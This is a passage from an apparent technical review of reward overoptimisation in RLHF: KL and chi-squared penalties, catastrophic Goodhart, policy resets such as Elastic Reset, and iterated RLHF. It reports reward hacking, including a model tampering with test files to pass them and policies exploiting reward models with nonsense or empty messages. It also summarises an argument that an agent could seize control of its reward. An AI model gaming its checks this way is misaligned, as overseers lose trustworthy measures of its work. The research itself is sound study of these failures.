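The constant $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them, with different values for each method. Gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-*n* sampling and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, then declines. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

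Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. A larger proxy therefore stays useful over a longer distance. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

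The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses, and the reinforcement learning formula above fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation.

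### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues obtained those curves without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty in a separate test, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty only made a run converge at an earlier point on the same curve. Early stopping alone could therefore reach any point on the curve, as Gao and colleagues noted in an online discussion of the results. The penalised runs had a higher proxy reward at each distance, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

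They saw signs that this result depends on the training settings, and they are less confident in it than in their other findings. In his textbook, Lambert instead claims that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but needs more training steps to reach that divergence. He cites no experiment for this.

Even if a KL penalty and early stopping are equivalent, the penalty has a practical advantage because nobody has to watch the run and decide when to stop it. But someone still has to choose the penalty coefficient β, which determines where the policy settles, and this is as hard as choosing a stopping point.

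Fresh preference data can raise the limit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, and training a new reward model on new responses before each one, would raise the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up.

### How preference data limits the useful distance

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data allowed higher gold rewards, but they found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It starts from an inequality that holds for any policy at KL divergence $K$ from the reference model, any reward $R$ with average $\mu$ under the reference model, and any positive number $t$:

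$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu\;\le\;\frac{K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]}{t}$$

If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of $t$ gives an upper bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain. At $K = 8$ nats, no policy can gain more than four standard deviations.

The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain. With $M$ comparisons, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower limit applies, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. Ignoring $p$, 500 times as much data therefore roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the best possible gain by about 40%.

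The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers selected or reweighted samples from the reference model instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same gain, so the best KL budget for a training run may be larger than theirs.

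### Rare, enormous rewards

The inequality above is useful only if the average of $e^{tR}$ is finite. The average is infinite for every $t > 0$ when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence then gives no protection, because for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target.

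A small construction shows why. Suppose an exploit earns a proxy reward of $t$ and no true reward. The policy raises the exploit's probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model, so the exploit adds about 10 points to the expected proxy reward whatever the value of $t$. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare the exploit was to begin with:

| Proxy reward of the exploit ($t$) | Its probability under the policy | KL if the reference probability is $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if the reference probability is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
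|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points approaches zero as the exploit becomes more extreme. With a light tail, it stays at about 10 nats. The policy in the bottom row uses the exploit once in a thousand responses, so its true reward is almost exactly that of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward ends up no better than before training, catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

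If the error in the proxy is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then a weaker KL penalty is always better, and the optimal policy's true reward provably grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues then checked which case applies to two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which would make them light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about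 0.02 points.

A reward model with light tails can still be hacked, however. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They describe a case in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses, so selecting more strongly for proxy score stops improving quality.

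Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur when the reward has a fixed maximum, as with test suites that return 0 or 1 and judges that grade from 1 to 5. Ordinary reward hacking still can, as in the previous section's three-response example, where the maximum reward was 5. With unbounded rewards, training might never reach the dangerous low-KL policies, because many other kinds of policy also score highly. Kwa and colleagues consider the danger greater when a controller holds the KL divergence at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can raise it further by making its hacks more extreme, without increasing the KL divergence, and quality can fall as a result.

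### Penalties that react to rare exploits

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a response becomes a million times more probable, the logarithm is only about 14. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

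In the bottom row of the table above, the heavy-tailed exploit has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this divergence to prove a lower limit on true reward. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. For an $r$-correlated proxy,

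$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proxy reward is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. A policy whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is $\chi^2$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of the error's standard deviations, so any remaining proxy gain must come from the part that follows the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and true reward, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a divergence of 6.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.625 standard deviations. If the divergence is 16 instead, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed.

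Developers can use the theorem to check whether a policy has a positive limit if they can estimate $r$ from true rewards on the reference policy's outputs. Training may still fail to find such a policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found no comparable guarantee for the usual KL penalty.

A badly chosen strength also does less harm with a chi-squared penalty than with a KL penalty. In the three-response example, a penalty of 0.15 points per unit of chi-squared divergence produces the better answer 98.7% of the time and the exploit 1.3%. The expected true reward is 1.97, compared with at most 1.49 under any KL penalty. Cutting the chi-squared penalty to a third of that strength raises the exploit's share only to 3.3%, whereas halving the KL coefficient β from 1 to 0.5 made the exploit the most common response.

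Measured differences are smaller. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a median gold reward of 16.94, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. The standard deviation across five random seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so chi-squared gave clearly more consistent results, but its higher reward could be due to chance. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths.

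*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same divergence to training on a fixed set of preference data. Its algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the implicit penalty combines chi-squared and KL divergence. With enough data, χPO is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, meaning that the responses the policy favours appear often in the data, and never to do much worse than the reference model. Methods with only a KL penalty generally need data that cover every policy they might choose, including the ones that exploit errors. χPO's guarantee does not extend to reinforcement learning with fresh samples.

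Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a whole family of stricter penalties, the Rényi divergences of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$. When a Rényi limit is binding, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $(r-c)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $c$ is a threshold. At $\alpha=2$, this factor rises linearly with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Responses that score below $c$ get no probability, so the policy loses some of the variety that a KL penalty preserves.

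Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence limits the proxy reward even for many heavy-tailed distributions. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, this result does not establish that true reward rises. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit built in, because it can't make any response more than *n* times as probable.

To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The comparison does not fully separate the type of penalty from its strength, because all the runs used β = 1 and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty.

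A more natural test used an attack that passes the policy's tokens straight to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can then give very high scores to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, this score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off. The KL run also produced more extreme scores than the Rényi runs. This shows that a policy can produce heavy-tailed rewards by exploiting a standard reward model. But Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the tail of the reward distribution under the reference model, which this experiment did not measure.

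### When the reference model only imitates good behaviour

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model, but developers usually place their trust in the people whose behaviour that model imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that closeness to the reference model implies little about closeness to the people. Suppose the people never take a harmful action that the reference model takes 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the people from the reference model can be only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

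Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis about how the people behave can be altered by adding a clause that says they maximise reward after some event that has never happened before. The altered program is only slightly longer, and no past data can count against it because the event has never occurred. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the imitator must keep giving the altered hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the original. A trained policy can therefore wait for the event and maximise reward from then on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

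More imitation data barely helps. A larger dataset includes more simple events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, so Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker form of the claim on Mixtral-8x7B. The policy played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The untrained model played the student and served as the reference. A constant penalty per token either failed to restrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy or, when made stronger, kept it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation into the network.

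Under the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the sentiment model gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which the reference model also predicted more empty turns. Under the 10-nat limit, the teacher did the same, but less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

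A KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher answers a worried student with repeated silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, so a low KL divergence per token does not rule out this behavior.

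The experiment supports the argument's claim that an imitator readily continues simple, repetitive behaviour once it has begun. It does not test the most worrying step, that a capable agent would find a simple plan to seize control of its reward and that the imitator would give such a plan enough probability. The KL limits were not unusually loose, since one of Ziegler and colleagues' targets was also 10 nats.

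As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remainder. If the true description of the people being imitated is among the hypotheses, a KL limit to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit to the people themselves. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, even approximately, so nobody has tested the proposal on one.

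Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy limited this way raises the probability of only reward-maximising actions, even if the reference perfectly copies the people it imitates. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

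### Tests with known exploits

Experiments that vary β in coding or agent environments with a known exploit appear to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the broadest sweep, but four of their five environments do not involve language. In these four, the policy acts over many steps, and small changes to each action can add up. In the blood-glucose simulator, for example, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time, stay close to the reference policy's actions, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

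They therefore also tested penalties on the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds with each penalty at its best strength, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
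|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators it kept the policy only about as good as the reference. Most of the further improvement came from measuring distance over situations as well as actions. In the glucose simulator, a KL penalty on the occupancy measure scored −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared penalty. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

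For verifiable rewards, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can also undo progress. When a checker gives some hacks the same reward as correct answers, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of those hacks to correct answers. This helps if training would otherwise have made hacks more common. But in one setting, training had reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over 10 seeds.

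Developers who can identify the exploit have more direct remedies. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to hack during supervised fine-tuning and could pass its tests by tampering with files. Deducting reward for detected tampering also reduced hacking on other programming tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Removing every hacking example from the fine-tuning data worked better, keeping hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Hacks were easy to detect in this environment because each one required editing a file, and a simple comparison with the original reveals the edit.

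## What happens when the model's weights are reset during training?

A policy reset overwrites the weights of the model in training with an earlier or averaged version. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not change the training objective. The policy drifts freely until the reset moves it part or all of the way back, and then training resumes.

A reset doesn't change which exploits the reward favours, so it can only delay reward hacking. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of responses at the start and training doubles its share every 100 steps. It reaches 3.2% after 500 steps and 51% after 900. Restoring the starting weights every 500 steps would keep the exploit at or below 3.2%, but it would also erase everything useful the policy had learned. A reset can therefore beat early stopping only if something else of value survives it, because otherwise each cycle repeats the first and the developers could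 have stopped at step 500 with the same result.

### Passing a language from teacher to student

These methods draw partly on research into how human languages evolve. In the theory of iterated learning, each generation learns its language from a limited sample of what the previous generation said. Features that are hard to learn from a small sample tend to disappear over generations.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) turns this into a training method for agents that have to solve a task by talking. It starts with a "seed" model trained on human text and then repeats the following steps:

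1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Let the teacher produce a set of outputs, and train the student to imitate them.
4. Discard the teacher and start again from the student.

The reward never updates the student directly. Instead, the student briefly imitates a sample of the teacher's outputs, which should transmit regular, useful changes more easily than arbitrary quirks. In the experiments, the method was better than standard baselines at both preserving the language's syntax and solving the task.

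*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of this method. Models trained with it assigned lower probability to real human text than models that kept training on human examples alongside the task. However, training on both tended to collapse late in the run. Lu and colleagues combined the two methods and reported that this reduced both problems in a translation game.

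### Resets against early overfitting

The other precursor, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), studied agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots. These agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and train on it repeatedly. They tend to overfit to whatever they saw first and then fail to learn from later experience, which the researchers call primacy bias.

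In an extreme test of how long the damage can last, the researchers let an agent collect 100 data points in a task where a four-legged robot has to run, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

In another test, the researchers took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step and gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly from the failed agent's experience, so the data had not caused the failure.

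Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network at regular intervals and keep the buffer. For the Atari agent, they reset only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps. For SAC, one of the robot-control agents, they reset all the networks completely every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, another robot-control agent that learns from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers. The table shows the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the results.

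| Agent | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR (26 Atari games) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC (robot control) | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ (robot control from images) | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two algorithms. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. In tasks where primacy bias was not a problem, such as teaching a simulated cheetah to run, the agent only returned to its previous level. In other tasks, it exceeded that level.

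Nikishin and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to the replay buffer. A reset erases the agent's learned behavior, but the buffer keeps all its past experience available for training. When the researchers periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

These resets return the networks to random weights to restore their ability to learn, rather than to limit drift. A language model with random weights would be useless, so resetting one has to mean going back to pretrained weights. Typical reinforcement learning for language models also has no replay buffer, because PPO discards its samples after a few updates.

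### How Elastic Reset works

In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues combined the two lines of work in an algorithm called Elastic Reset. Aaron Courville of the Mila institute in Montreal co-wrote both the study of primacy bias and the Elastic Reset paper. Noukhovitch had presented a workshop paper in 2022 on KL penalties as a remedy for language drift.

Elastic Reset keeps three sets of weights: the policy $\theta$, the starting model $\theta_0$, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy, $\bar\theta$, which begins as a copy of $\theta_0$. Training then works as follows:

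1. Update the policy as usual, for example with PPO.
2. Update the average: $\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta$. The decay rate $\eta$ is slightly below 1.
3. Every $n$ steps, set the policy to the average: $\theta\leftarrow\bar\theta$.
4. Immediately afterwards, set the average to the starting model: $\bar\theta\leftarrow\theta_0$.
5. Keep the value function, which is the critic that predicts reward, and continue training.

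Step 3 pulls the policy back without erasing all its progress, because the average contains some of what the policy has learned. Step 4 makes sure the next average again includes the starting model.

The value function, or critic, partly makes up for the lack of a replay buffer. PPO reinforces a response when it earns more than the critic predicted. A new critic would have to learn which prompts and partial responses tend to lead to high rewards, and its early predictions would push the policy in poor directions. A critic kept through the reset already has this information. Its predictions are somewhat wrong at first, because it learned them from a policy that earned more, but they are a much better starting point than a new critic's. GRPO has no critic, so a reset during GRPO training would rely entirely on what the average retains.

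Elastic Reset must store two extra copies of the model, the averaged model and the starting model. Training uses these copies only when it updates the average or resets the model, so they can sit in ordinary memory rather than on the GPU, whereas the reference model for a KL penalty is in constant use.

### Three experiments

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested Elastic Reset on the French–English–German translation game, in which the reward depends only on the final German translation and the intermediate English tends to degrade. The table lists its final scores alongside those of the other methods.

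| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With continued training on French-to-English | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on German and 5.5 points higher on English. It also beat continued training on both measures, without the French-to-English examples that continued training relies on. This is the clearest of the three results because the English score compares the output with reference translations that the reward does not use.

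The next experiment trained GPT-2 to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Elastic Reset reached an average sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for PPO. The difference is small, and it provides little evidence about reward hacking because the same classifier supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores.

The largest experiment used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With PPO, its success rate on the programming test HumanEval fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the rate stayed at 11.0% and the model earned more reward than with PPO. HumanEval is a fair test of lost abilities because it wasn't used in training, but it has only 164 problems, and the gap between the two methods is about five problems.

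Elastic Reset can be combined with a KL penalty, and the main comparisons did not always use the same penalty coefficient, β, for every method. A difference in β alone can change both reward and drift, so these comparisons do not always isolate the effect of the resets. In the film-review task, however, Elastic Reset with no KL penalty (β = 0) matched the best result that PPO achieved with one. Resets can therefore replace a KL penalty in at least one small setting.

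### How far back does a reset go?

The idea behind Elastic Reset is that the average lies somewhere between the current policy and the starting model. Whether it lies near the middle or almost on top of the current policy depends on how many times the average has been updated since it was last reset. After $m$ updates,

$$\bar\theta_m=\eta^m\,\theta_0+(1-\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\eta^{\,m-i}\,\theta_i$$

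After $m$ updates with decay rate $\eta$, the starting model's share of the average is $\eta^m$. Noukhovitch and colleagues used decay rates of 0.99 and 0.995, which halve this share every 69 and 138 updates respectively.

In a simplified case, the policy moves away from the starting model in a straight line at constant speed. For this case, the next table gives the starting model's share of the average and how much of the distance travelled remains after the first reset.

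| Updates of the average before the reset | Share of starting model (η = 0.99) | Distance remaining (η = 0.99) | Share of starting model (η = 0.995) | Distance remaining (η = 0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 61% | 22% |
| 300 | 5% | 69% | 22% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 0.7% | 80% |
| 20,000 | effectively 0 | 99.5% | effectively 0 | 99.0% |

Resets in these experiments could be tens of thousands of training steps apart. If the average changes at every step, it reflects only the last few hundred steps. It is then technically between the current and starting models, but so close to the current one that the reset would undo at most about 1% of the movement away from the starting model. Setting the average back to the starting model would also be pointless, since no trace of that model would remain by the next reset.

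The description fits much better if the average changes only occasionally. With 20,000 steps between resets and η = 0.99, updating the average once every 200 steps would give the first row of the table, and the reset would undo almost two thirds of the movement.

Moving the policy back by 1% could hardly explain a gain of more than 5 BLEU in English. Either the average changed much more slowly than one update per step implies, or most of the gain had another cause, possibly the averaging itself. Weights fluctuate from batch to batch, and averaging them over a few hundred steps removes much of this noise even if it barely moves the policy back. Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should therefore check the number of updates between resets before copying a value of η.

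The same arithmetic shows why the average has to return to the starting model. Take 100 updates per cycle with η = 0.99, and call the distance that the policy travels in one cycle $L$. If the average were never reset, each cycle would leave the policy $0.37L$ further away, and after ten cycles it would be $3.7L$ from the start. With the reset, its distance $p$ after each cycle follows

$$p_{k+1}=0.63\,p_k+0.37\,L$$

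This settles at about $1.0L$. The policy then swings between roughly one and two cycle lengths from the starting model, however long training continues. Under the straight-line assumption, Elastic Reset therefore limits how far the weights can drift, whereas resetting the policy to a plain running average does not.

### Choosing when to reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset interval by hand. If the interval is too short, the policy can't recover the reward it lost in the previous reset. If it is too long, the policy may already be exploiting the reward, and a reset that moves it two thirds of the way back may still leave the exploit common. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't easily tell these cases apart.

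The method's results also depend on how long after a reset the model is evaluated. Reward and drift both fall at a reset and then rise again, so the method looks better on drift just after a reset and better on reward much later.

No independent team appears to have published work that replicates Elastic Reset on a larger model or tests it against a gold reward. In later work on reward hacking, Noukhovitch, Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference model instead of the policy.

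### Restarting the policy in every round

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a related experiment that does use a gold reward. They studied training over several rounds, with new preference data collected in each. In every round, the latest policy writes pairs of responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model picks the better one, a new proxy reward model learns from those choices, and PPO trains the policy against the proxy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy 70 million. Most configurations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

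At the start of each round, the researchers set the policy's weights in one of three ways:

- They restarted from the original supervised model, which is a complete policy reset.
- They continued from the last round's policy, with no reset.
- They interpolated between the weights from which the last round started and those with which it ended.

Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive gold reward even at such distances. The best results came from restarting the policy and training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far.

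Policies that continued from the last round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy. After so much optimisation, the policy's outputs varied too little for further training to improve it. The amount of preference data does not explain the failure, because policies that restarted improved in every round under the same data-sampling scheme.

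Restarting discards the policy but keeps the preference data, which here serves as a replay buffer. The data includes responses from policies that had begun to hack their reward model. The gold model labels those responses as bad, so the next reward model scores them lower. A fresh policy trains against the corrected scores without having learned to hack the earlier reward model. The last round's policy would train against the same scores, but it would start with the hacking behavior already learned.

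This also limits what the experiment can show about Elastic Reset, which keeps the same reward model throughout. Better reward models account for part of the improvement from round to round, and restarting the policy without new labels would repeat the first round.

Interpolation is closer to Elastic Reset. The starting weights for round $k$ are

$$\theta^{\text{init}}_k=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{init}}_{k-1}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

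where $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights at the end of the previous round. (A larger $\eta$ here means a weaker reset, the opposite of its role in Elastic Reset.) Gold reward rose steadily over the rounds with this method, but stayed below that of a full restart, and interpolation could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly. It worked noticeably better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. The researchers suspect that it could catch up with full restarts given more rounds, since a restart discards useful progress every time.

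The formula may partly explain interpolation's difficulties. With $\eta=0.5$, the original model makes up half of the starting weights in the second round, a quarter in the third and an eighth in the fourth. Interpolation has no equivalent of step 4 of Elastic Reset, which returns the average to the original model, so the policy begins each round further from that model. The KL penalty did little to limit this drift, because with interpolation it measured distance from the new starting weights, and β was so small (0.0001) that 200 nats of divergence reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

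### Partial resets when data is reused

Later work has also used resets for their original purpose, to let a network keep learning from data it has already seen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, first checked whether language models suffer from primacy bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch of maths preference data, then on the rest of the data as normal. Its maths performance never caught up with that of a model trained normally throughout.

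Their method, LoRR, goes through each batch three times, with new responses from the policy each time, and before each pass it moves the policy towards the starting model:

$$\theta\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ means no reset, and $\alpha=0$ restores the starting weights. By default, LoRR resets only the output projections of the attention layers, which are a small part of the network. It also mixes in original training data and adds a supervised loss that grows from pass to pass.

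The researchers tried several values of α with DPO and measured accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

| α | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.25 | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.75 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 (no reset) | 41.7% | 36.1% |

The model scored 37.7% and 35.1% before training, so a full reset of these projections before every pass removed nearly all the gains from training. Moderate resets helped a little. At α = 0.5, accuracy was 1.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.8 points higher on MATH than without a reset. Three rounds of ordinary DPO gave 41.9% and 36.1%, almost the same as LoRR without the weight reset. In this setting, the reset therefore seems to account for LoRR's improvement over DPO, although gains this small could easily vary between runs.

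With each of five preference-training algorithms, LoRR gave the Llama model a higher average score on six maths benchmarks than three ordinary rounds of the same algorithm did. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points, and the largest came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

When LoRR reset every layer, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 37.8%, about where it had started. Elastic Reset also changes every layer, but its reward recovered. The difference is probably due to how often each method resets. LoRR resets before every pass over a batch, so the policy has very little time to relearn what it lost, while Elastic Reset trains for long stretches between resets.

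LoRR provides little evidence about drift. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare their methods by accuracy rather than by distance from the starting model. Their algorithm also replaces the reference model with the current policy after each pass, which allows more drift while the weight reset limits it.

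## What happens when the reference model is moved forward instead?

Moving the reference model forward lets the policy drift further than a fixed reference would. Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, the KL penalty returns to zero. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves before the next reset, but nothing limits its total distance from the starting model.

Developers move the reference model forward mainly to keep long training runs from stalling. Most of the evidence is accuracy scores on tasks with checkable answers. Two studies looked for overoptimisation or reward hacking under less reliable rewards. One found less overoptimisation with a moving reference, but the other found reward hacking once the fixed reference had no remaining influence.

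### Why a fixed reference can stall training

When the weights have moved a small distance $\delta$ from the reference model in a given direction, the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model's outputs change with movement in that direction. The penalty therefore pulls the policy back with a force of $\beta\lambda\delta$. If the reward pushes outwards with a constant force $g$, the two forces cancel at $\delta=g/(\beta\lambda)$ and learning stops there, even if better policies lie further out. Moving the reference model to that point removes the pull, so the policy can travel the same distance again.

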